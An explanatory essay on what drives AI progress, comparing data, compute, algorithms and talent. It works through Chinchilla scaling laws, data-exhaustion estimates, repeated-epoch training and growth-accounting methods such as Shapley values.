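# Data, compute, talent and algorithms: what drives AI progress and which input is scarce

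## The four inputs and what it means for one to matter most

Developers build today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems through training, in which a computer program gradually adjusts itself to fit a very large set of examples. Training requires computers to do the arithmetic, data to learn from, algorithms that specify how the program learns, and skilled people to put it all together. Developers have kept increasing their use of all four, and the systems have kept improving. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement each input accounts for and which one developers are short of today. Governments also care about which one they could keep from a rival.

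### The AI triad and the people behind it

The usual list of inputs to AI progress includes data, algorithms and computing power but omits talent. Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, called these three inputs the AI triad in a 2020 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The paper defines modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long used this division, and Buchanan did not claim to have invented it.

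Computing power, or compute, means both the chips and data centres and the amount of calculation they perform. Data means whatever a system learns from, such as web pages, images, recordings and, increasingly, "synthetic" material that other programs generate. Algorithms are the design of the system and the procedure for training it. Buchanan's worked example was GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020. It could not have been built without all three inputs. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed a program with about 175 billion adjustable numbers to predict the next word, then ran it on high-performance computers for days.

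The list has lasted. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to write, still name compute, algorithmic advances and data as the drivers of progress at the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. They also give rough growth rates. The compute that goes into training the most compute-hungry models has grown about fivefold a year, and training data sets about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of somewhere between two and six each year. (That is a wide range, and part of the argument over what drives progress is an argument about where in it the truth lies.)

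Other lists add talent, which the triad omits. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023), also at CSET, list talented researchers alongside algorithms, data sets and hardware. CEA's *AI Talent Report* (2025), by economists at the White House, explains why talent matters: highly skilled workers develop the algorithms, curate the data, run the training and design the chips. Labour is also a large expense for the companies that train frontier models, at 29 to 49 percent of total costs according to the same economists.

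Talent differs from the other three inputs because it contributes to a training run only indirectly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress in two stages. In one, human labour, with growing help from AI systems, produces better algorithms. In the other, those algorithms combine with training compute and data to produce a more capable system. A researcher therefore improves the final system through a better algorithm or, though the paper's diagram leaves this out, a better data set, so counting talent as a fourth input of the same kind as data, compute and algorithms risks counting it twice.

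Compute is also used in both stages. Developers use it for the final training run of a released model, but also to test ideas, most of which fail. These experiments help produce algorithms, so an improvement that looks like cleverness alone may have needed many chips to find. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development.

### What happens in training

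Most of these arguments centre on language models. Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers in the model, called weights, which start out more or less random. During training, the computer compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable, and repeats the process on further tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the largest runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> (a hundred trillion trillion) FLOP by 2025.

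Most of that work has traditionally gone into pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model is trained on trillions of tokens of general text. According to Bengio and colleagues, this occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training then adjusts its behaviour using worked examples, people's judgements of its answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a shortcut called distillation. By early 2026, a growing share of the improvement in models was coming from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

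There are two main ways to measure whether an input improved a model. One is loss, the model's prediction error on text, so lower is better. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 1 bit; if it gave one eighth, the loss is 3 bits. The model's score is its average loss over a large amount of text. The score can't fall to zero, because text is not fully predictable. *On AI Scaling*, an essay for non-specialists, gives the example of a data set with 2 bits of real unpredictability per token. No model can average less than 2 bits on it, and a model with a flawed design may get stuck at 2.1 however long it trains. The lowest loss a model can reach therefore depends on its algorithm as well as the data.

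Benchmarks are the other measure. They are standard sets of tasks with checkable answers, such as the PhD-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. They come closer to measuring what people want from a model, but their scores are easier to inflate. If the test questions have leaked into the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and Bengio and colleagues note that most developers neither track nor disclose such leaks.

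One measure can improve without the other. Language models became abruptly better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, even though their weights, and therefore their loss, had not changed. Which input seems most responsible for progress therefore depends partly on the measure used.

### The claim that data decides

In the late 2010s many people thought data was the input that mattered most. The best-known advocate of this view was Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China. In September 2018 he told a forum that if data were the petroleum of the AI era, China would be its Saudi Arabia (Gao and Wu, 2018, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*). His book *AI Superpowers*, which made the same case, came out days later and became a bestseller. According to The Wire China, US senators eagerly read advance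 copies.

Lee's argument is stronger than the slogan. Lee held that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. The big breakthrough, deep learning (the layered networks behind all the systems above), had already happened, and Lee said in the IEEE Spectrum interview *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* that many practitioners now knew the algorithms well. A lead in research was therefore worth much less than before. A passage that Quotewise attributes to Lee says that talent yields diminishing returns past a certain threshold. After that, "data makes all the difference", and an average engineer with far more data can beat the world's leading experts.

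On this view, China had the advantage in data. *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Pressman and Chandler, 2018) summarises the case. China had more than 800 million internet users, who ran more of their daily lives through their phones than Americans did and seemed less worried about privacy. Lee told CBS News that people in China ordered takeaway food 10 times as much as Americans, made 50 times as many mobile payments and ordered 300 times as many shared bicycles. He acknowledged that Google probably had more users than the Chinese company Tencent. But Tencent's app WeChat recorded far more about each person, and its users shared a language and habits. Lee thought this could make their data better for training than scattered data from many countries. He expected China to catch up with the United States in about five years.

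Records of bicycle hire help predict who will hire a bicycle, but developers don't use them to pretrain language models, which learn mostly from text gathered across the internet. The core of Lee's argument can still apply to other kinds of data. *The Data Scaling Hypothesis*, a later forum post, makes the general claim that the quality and quantity of training data is by far the most important determinant of a model's performance. It counts as data any information from outside the model, including the rewards in reinforcement learning and the verified answers to mathematics problems. Combined with Lee's view of talent and of nations, the strongest version of the claim is that good data, of whatever kind current systems need, matters more than compute, algorithms or elite researchers, and that the country with the most of it will lead.

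Buchanan took the other side. Foreign Affairs' *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an article of his from 2020, conceded that China did well in both data and algorithms. It then argued that policy debates had neglected compute, without which progress "grinds to a halt", and which gave some nations leverage over others. Looking back in late 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said that events had borne this out. (Buchanan is not a neutral judge, having helped to bring in the US controls on chip exports.)

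### Share, binding input, lever

Lee and Buchanan were partly answering different questions. "Which input matters most?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

The input that matters most could be the one that contributed the largest share of the improvement between one year's models and another's. It could also be the one that would raise output most if developers had more of it than they do now, which economists call the binding input, or the bottleneck. Or, if the question is about power, it could be the one a government can withhold from others. Lee's threshold for talent is a claim about which input would help most at the margin, and the comparison with Saudi Arabia is a claim about who holds the supply, so neither shows how much data contributed to past progress.

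Researchers give different answers when the question changes. Musser and colleagues surveyed more than 400 of them. According to *The AI innovation race*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 59 percent named compute as the main driver of the previous decade's progress, but only 40 percent expected it to be the main driver of the next, with algorithms gaining. CSET reports that, in the same survey, the heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough of it, while talent was the more common constraint across the whole sample. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about automating AI research in which some researchers named data as the limit and others named compute or human time.

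An input can be the bottleneck on AI progress without being a useful lever for policy. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?* describes the prevailing story as one in which compute will be the key bottleneck and is therefore a convenient lever for policymakers. That inference also assumes that policymakers can control access to compute. If the bottleneck were instead a few good ideas that anyone could read in published papers, policymakers couldn't use it as a lever.

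As a toy example, suppose that training on one unit of text takes one unit of compute, that chips without text sit idle, and that training on the same text twice achieves nothing. Output $Y$ is then the smaller of compute $C$ and data $D$, or $Y=\min(C,D)$. A developer has 100 units of compute and 150 of text.

| Situation | Compute | Text | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 150 | 100 |
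| 10 percent more text | 100 | 165 | 100 |
| 10 percent more compute | 110 | 150 | 110 |
| No text at all | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The developer here cannot build a model without text, but text is not the binding constraint because more of it would not improve the model. AI is impossible without data, but that does not show that data is scarce.

A hostile government that takes away part of an input reduces output only if the loss exceeds the developer's surplus of that input. If it takes a quarter of the text, the developer still has 112.5 units, more than the chips can use, and output stays at 100. If it takes a quarter of the compute, output drops to 75. But if the developer had started with 200 units of compute, losing a quarter would have left 150, just enough for all the text, and output would not have fallen.

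Asking which input mattered most in the past gives yet another answer. Suppose that some years earlier the developer had 10 units of each input and an output of 10, and that output has since grown by 90. Neither more compute alone nor more text alone would have produced any of that growth. One reasonable way to divide the credit, called the Shapley value, is to average what each input contributes over every possible order of adding them. Compute contributes 0 if it is added first and 90 if it is added second, and the same is true of text, so each gets 45. Text therefore gets half the credit for past growth, even though another unit of text would now add nothing.

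Real inputs are rarely this rigid. A developer with spare chips can still get better results by building a larger model or training on the same text again, and scaling laws are formulas that estimate the gain. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. In the toy example, the elasticity is 1 for compute and 0 for text. In practice, both figures probably lie in between, and how much a shortage of one input limits progress depends on how well the others can substitute for it. That is hard to measure. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) studies research compute and human labour in four AI companies, and finds that the two are strong substitutes under one set of assumptions but must be used in almost fixed proportions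 under another.

The binding input also changes over time. If the toy developer's compute grows fivefold a year and its text grows 2.5-fold, the rates Bengio and colleagues give for real developers, its surplus of text runs out in about seven months. After that, text is the binding input and chips sit idle.

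## How scaling laws tie data to compute

The toy developer's chips sat idle once the text ran out because each unit of text could use only one unit of compute. Real developers can use spare chips to train a larger model, which needs more arithmetic for every token and usually reaches a lower loss on the same text. The amount of text needed to use up a compute budget therefore depends on the size of the model. Researchers look for the best combination of model size and amount of text by training hundreds of small models and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to their losses. They can then extend the formula to larger budgets.

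### The Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The law's usual name, Chinchilla, is that of a model they built to test it:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

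Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the team chose to match the measured losses. $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the second term to a model too small to represent all the patterns in language, and the third to too little data. The second term shrinks as $N$ grows and the third as $D$ grows, but both shrink ever more slowly. With the published value of 0.28 for $\beta$, each doubling of $D$ removes about 18 percent of what remains of the third term.

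The compute for a training run depends on the same two numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted two operations per parameter to process each token, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. That gives

$$C \approx 6ND$$

With a fixed budget $C$, doubling the model size halves the number of tokens the developer can afford to process. To find the best split, substitute $D = C/(6N)$ into the law and set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero. The result is

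$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

In words, the split is best when one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more tokens. If parameters would help more, the developer should shift compute towards a larger model. Solving for the two quantities gives

$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \quad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \quad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

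Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are similar, both exponents are close to a half, so the best model size and the best amount of text each grow roughly as the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the exponents in two ways that don't rely on the formula. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of various sizes at each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Both methods put the exponents between 0.49 and 0.51. A developer with a hundred times the compute should then use about ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The team's projections for different sizes of model were:

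| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 20 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.5 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 21 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 216 trillion |

### The earlier advice

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had found a very different split. In their results, the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of text only as $C^{0.27}$, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text. They concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data."

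Developers built their models accordingly. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind used the same number of tokens for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference partly on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Developers normally lower it on a schedule during a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all its runs, whatever their length, so a model measured partway through a run performed worse than one whose run was planned to end at that point. Many of the team's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

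Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own formulas contradicted each other at large scale. If training followed their advice, the predicted loss would eventually fall below what their formula for data allowed with so little text. They estimated that this would happen at around 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. DeepMind soon came close to that much compute, using about 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train Gopher.

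The DeepMind team then tested its proposed split by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters (70 billion) and was trained on more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 percent, and did better in 51 of the subjects. This is good evidence for the new proportions, but the comparison isn't perfectly clean because the team also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and that change helped by itself in smaller trials. Researchers usually count the gain from better proportions as an improvement in algorithms, even though Chinchilla needed far more text.

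### Why data and compute are hard to credit separately

A thousandfold increase in compute requires only about 6.5 times as much text under the Kaplan exponents, but about 32 times as much under the Chinchilla exponents. The correction made text much more important, but it also tied the amount needed more closely to compute. The growth rates that Bengio and colleagues report fit the Chinchilla exponents quite well. Compute grows fivefold a year, which implies that data sets should grow by the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold, and they actually grow 2.5-fold.

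Developers usually increase training text and compute together, so it is hard to tell from past models how much each contributed to an improvement. Every added token takes compute to process, and adding compute without adding text would have improved the models less. To separate the two effects, researchers need training runs that depart from the usual proportions of text and compute, or a formula fitted to such runs.

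### Cutting each input tenfold

The Chinchilla law is such a formula, so it can say what a developer would lose by having less of each input. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Start with Chinchilla itself. For 70 billion parameters the second term is 0.083, and for 1.4 trillion tokens the third is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. (The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.)

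With only 140 billion tokens of text and the same compute, the developer can train a model with 700 billion parameters if it uses each token once. The second term falls to 0.038, but the third rises to 0.311, and the loss is about 2.04.

If the developer instead has a tenth of the compute but can use any amount of text, the best split is a model of about 11 billion parameters trained on 850 billion tokens, which has a loss of about 2.03. The two cuts raise the loss by almost the same amount.

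However, the formula's published constants are inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours and positions of points in a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. One cause was that $\beta$ had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical data set. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The early stop also made the error margins far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins of that size would have required about 600,000 training runs.

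The error affects the best split between parameters and data. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20. Their own refit gives about 20, so the main finding still holds. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), a paper on recovering numbers from charts, rechecked the same figure and again found an exponent of about 0.50, with an error margin more than forty times as wide as the published one.

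Here are both cuts under both sets of constants, along with two cases in which the developer gets more of something:

| Situation | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| A tenth of the text, same compute | 2.04 | 2.03 |
| A tenth of the compute, any amount of text | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| Same compute, any amount of text | 1.93 | 1.97 |
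| Ten times the compute, same text | 1.89 | 1.93 |

With the refitted constants, the compute cut raises loss about 1.5 times as much as the data cut does. But I would not rely much on that ranking, because the data cut leaves the model with only 0.2 tokens per parameter.

Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were strangely high, up to 70 percent above those of models with similar compute. The data cut therefore probably does more harm than either column shows, at least for a developer who uses each token only once.

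The last two rows are less symmetrical. Unlimited text barely helps a developer with no more compute to process it, whereas ten times the compute helps even with the same text. The limiting input therefore depends on how much text is available per unit of compute. It is compute as long as developers can find all the text they need to make full use of their compute. Once they can't, the formula sets a floor on the loss. With 1.4 trillion tokens and the published constants, no model of any size gets below 1.85.

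### Why small models get so much text

Developers often deliberately train on far more text than the 20-to-1 rule implies. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule gives the lowest training loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards, about two operations per parameter for every token. A company that expects heavy use therefore has good reason to train a smaller model on more text.

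Under the refitted law, a model with 35 billion parameters, half Chinchilla's size, needs about 3.6 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, or just over 100 per parameter. Training it takes 30 percent more compute than training Chinchilla, but processing each token in use takes half as much. The savings offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. At the 100 billion words a day that OpenAI reportedly generated in 2024, that would take around three weeks. Under the same law, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla's loss, however much text it was trained on.

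Villalobos, Ho and colleagues use the term "overtraining" for training a model on more data than is compute-optimal (*Will we run out of data?*, 2022, revised 2024). They estimate that Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, had close to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters in its 8-billion-parameter version and about 10 times in its 70-billion-parameter version. Developers overtrain their largest models less because the extra training costs much more.

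Overtraining saves compute when the model is later used, but it increases the demand for text. With the same training compute, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold takes about 2.2 times as many tokens.

### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of web text from the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, and the average amount of text on a page. That gives roughly 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is poor, and they judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without much harm to performance. They then multiplied the result by three to five, because developers can train on the same text more than once.

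Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the forecast, estimates the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest known training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If those trends continued, a single training run would use the whole stock some time between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Fivefold overtraining would bring the date forward by about a year.

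As a rough check, the square-root rule implies that a compute-optimal run using the full stock of data would take about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, around 500 times the 10<sup>26</sup> that the largest runs had probably passed by 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year, runs would reach that size in just under four years.

The group first forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026, according to Fortune (2024). It later pushed the date back, partly because researchers had found better ways to use web data and to train on it repeatedly. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get round the shortage, for example with synthetic or non-text data.

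Producing more human text looks hopeless at this scale. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write about 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social media platforms hold a lot of text, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also raise serious privacy and legal problems.

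A worldwide total also hides shortages in particular languages and subjects. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that most languages have several orders of magnitude less text than training a large model would require. Lovelace and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics and code. A developer can therefore lack enough text in Basque while being limited by compute in general English.

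### Training on the same text again

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text several times, and each pass is called an epoch. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the Chinchilla law treats a repeated token exactly like a new one. The law therefore cannot show how much the extra passes improve a model.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure the difference. Up to four epochs, they found, repeated text is nearly as good as new. Their model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. They then replaced $D$ in the law with an effective amount of data:

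$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of extra passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a constant estimated at about 15. Under the formula, repeated tokens are worth almost as much as new ones when $R$ is small. The effective data never exceeds about 16 times the unique text, however large $R$ becomes.

This changes the data cut a great deal. With 140 billion tokens and Chinchilla's compute, the developer no longer needs a 700-billion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter model can make ten passes instead. The effective data is then about 1.09 trillion tokens, and the published constants give a loss of 1.95 instead of 2.04. (That is optimistic, since it leaves out a second discount that Muennighoff and colleagues apply to models too large for their text.)

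Under the formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Later work has found that heavy repetition can make a model overfit, learning quirks of its training text that don't carry over to new text. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for this. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to $R \times N/U$, so it grows with the number of extra passes ($R$) and with the size of the model ($N$) relative to its unique text ($U$).

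They tested the change by training the best model according to each law. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the best model was 950 million parameters trained for 7 epochs under Muennighoff's law, and 2.2 billion parameters trained for 3 epochs under theirs. The larger model did clearly better, with a perplexity (another measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 17.7 against 19.3. This is stronger evidence than a close fit to past runs, because they made the prediction before training the models.

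Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, explain much of the disagreement about how many epochs are safe. When the amount of unique text stayed fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number hardly changes if the unique text grows along with the model. They also found that, at 20 training tokens per parameter (counting repeats), repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about five and a half epochs.

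Their formula for the loss added by repetition makes ten passes look much worse. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it gives an increase of roughly 0.28, more than the entire increase from the original data cut. But the formula is based on models with at most 361 million parameters, so neither figure is a safe guide to a model about 200 times larger.

The difference is clearer when each input is cut to a quarter. Training four times on 350 billion tokens raises the loss by less than 0.01 on Muennighoff's formula and by about 0.03 on Chai and Xiong's. Cutting compute to a quarter raises it by about 0.05. A moderate shortage of text therefore seems to hurt less than an equal shortage of compute, because developers can train on the same text again but have no similar way to reuse compute.

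### Plenty of compute, little text

Repeating data eventually stops helping. In Chai and Xiong's fitted results for 500 million unique tokens, a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs had the lowest loss. Using more compute than that, for either a larger model or more epochs, raised the loss.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, use the same idea to define which input binds. A run is compute-bound if more passes over the text, or over paraphrases of it, would still lower the loss. It is data-bound if only new text would help, and model-bound if the model is too small to benefit from either. In their experiments, the compute-bound region shrinks as models grow, so a large model exhausts the value of its text sooner. They estimate that the familiar four epochs suit only models of around 3 billion parameters near the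 20-to-1 ratio. (This too is an extrapolation, from models of at most 600 million parameters, and Chai and Xiong disagree with them about whether a higher ratio makes repetition more or less useful.)

When text runs out also depends on the training method. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that compute for pretraining grows about fourfold a year and web text only about 3 percent. They trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With standard settings, more passes over the data and more parameters soon made the models worse. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so discourages overfitting, fixed this. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew.

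They got even better results by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each performed as well together as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. By extrapolation, they estimated that this factor would rise to 5.17 with unlimited compute. The final system can also be smaller, since distilling eight models into one of 300 million parameters kept 83 percent of the benefit.

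Compute can therefore replace some text, but it takes a lot of compute to do so. To get the lowest loss they could from 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues used about 7,000 times the compute that the Chinchilla law would assign to that much text. A developer could do this with a small collection of specialised documents, but not with the whole web. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) makes the best split depend on the price of text. Chinchilla's split is best when text is free, and as text becomes more expensive, the best split shifts towards smaller collections and more epochs.

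Adding chips cannot always make up for limited data, because training proceeds in steps and each step starts from the weights the last one produced. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that getting the best results from a fixed body of text can take so many sequential steps that time, rather than the number of chips, limits a developer with a deadline.

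## Growth accounting: dividing past progress among the inputs

Researchers use scaling laws to estimate what a developer would gain from more of an input, and growth accounting to estimate how much each input contributed to past progress. Economists developed growth accounting to explain why countries become richer. They measure how fast output and the inputs grew, calculate how much of the output growth came from the inputs, and attribute the rest, called the residual, to better technology.

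### The residual

Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870*, compared the American economy of the 1870s with that of 1944 to 1953. Output per person had roughly quadrupled. Capital per person, including land, buildings and equipment, had about tripled, but hours of work per person had fallen slightly, and an index combining the two had risen only 14 percent. Almost all of the growth in output per person therefore came from higher output per unit of input. Abramovitz knew little about what had caused this increase, and called its importance "some sort of measure of our ignorance".

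The economist Robert Solow gave the calculation its standard form a year later. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, a history of the idea, starts from an economy whose output $Q$ depends on its capital $K$, its labour $L$ and its general efficiency $A$. The growth of $A$ is then whatever remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour:

$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} = \frac{\Delta Q}{Q} - s_K\frac{\Delta K}{K} - s_L\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

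The weights $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. Solow could use them because an input's share of income equals its elasticity if the input earns what its last unit adds to output. Between 1948 and 1996, output in American private business grew by 3.4 percent a year, capital by 3.7 percent and labour by 1.4 percent. With weights of about a third for capital and two thirds for labour, the inputs account for 2.2 percentage points of output growth, which leaves a residual of 1.2.

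The residual includes inventions and better management, but as Hulten points out, it also includes measurement errors and uncounted inputs. If economists count hours of work and ignore schooling, a better-educated workforce looks like better technology. Abramovitz had earlier thought that the usual measures left out so much investment in health, education and research that they probably overstated the rise in productivity.

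In 1967 Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued that careful measurement should make the residual disappear. They broke capital and labour down into different types, made several other corrections, and found that the residual had almost gone. Edward Denison replied that part of the difference from his own results came from the years they had chosen, and part from an adjustment for how heavily firms used their equipment, which they had estimated from electricity use. Without these, he found, the residual was still far from zero. (Economists never fully settled the argument.)

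### Chess, weather and oil

A benchmark score doesn't pay income to compute or data, so researchers who study AI have no income shares to use as weights. They estimate the weights from records of many past systems instead. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, did this for five uses of computers. For each one, they collected past figures for performance and computing power and fitted a line relating the two:

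| Field | Gain associated with ten times the computing power | Variation in performance that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | Drilling success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

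In all five fields, computing power must increase tenfold for each further gain of the same size. Chess programs improved steadily only because their computing power kept multiplying, growing about 100 million times larger between 1957 and 2019.

The last column is easy to misread as the share of progress that compute caused. Chess algorithms also improved over those decades, and a formula that contains only computing power attributes to it the effects of anything else that rose at the same time. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, since they count the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power as part of its contribution. They defend the causal claim by citing engineering tests. For instance, the US weather agency can run a forecast for two hours instead of one and see whether it improves. Such tests show that compute helps, but they don't measure how much of the historical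 improvement it caused.

Work by Tom Adamczewski, cited in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), provides a more direct check for chess by comparing programs at a fixed computer speed. Adamczewski found that hardware had been about twice as important as software. That would give software around a third of the credit, compared with the 12 percent that the fitted line leaves for everything other than computing power.

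Some of the other figures rest on little data. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and could work out the compute for only five systems. They had planned to study four oil companies but had usable data for only one.

### Splitting a joint gain

Including algorithms in the formula creates a further difficulty, because the benefit of one input can depend on the amount of another. Suppose an old model scores 20 on a test. It would score 50 with more compute alone, 30 with better algorithms alone, and 80 with both. The separate gains add up to only 40 points, so it is unclear how much of the 60-point combined gain is due to compute.

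The answer depends on which change comes first:

| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 30 | 30 |
| Algorithms first | 50 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 20 |

The Shapley value, which gave the toy developer's text half the credit for past growth, averages the results from the two orders. Compute therefore gets 40 of the 60 points and algorithms get 20. Alone, the change in compute would have added only 30 points and the change in algorithms only 10. The other 20 points appear only when the model has both, and the Shapley value divides them equally. With three inputs, the calculation averages over all six possible orders.

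Dividing the joint gain equally is a convention. It has some attractive properties, such as shares that always add up to the whole gain and equal credit for inputs with identical effects. But the result also depends on how finely researchers divide the inputs. Suppose the toy developer's compute is split into chips and electricity, both indispensable and both growing tenfold along with the text. The three inputs now get equal credit, so text's share falls from a half to a third, although nothing about the text has changed.

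In some fields, researchers can measure all four scores. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. The experimenters ran 2019 solvers on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so the Shapley value would give hardware and software about equal credit.

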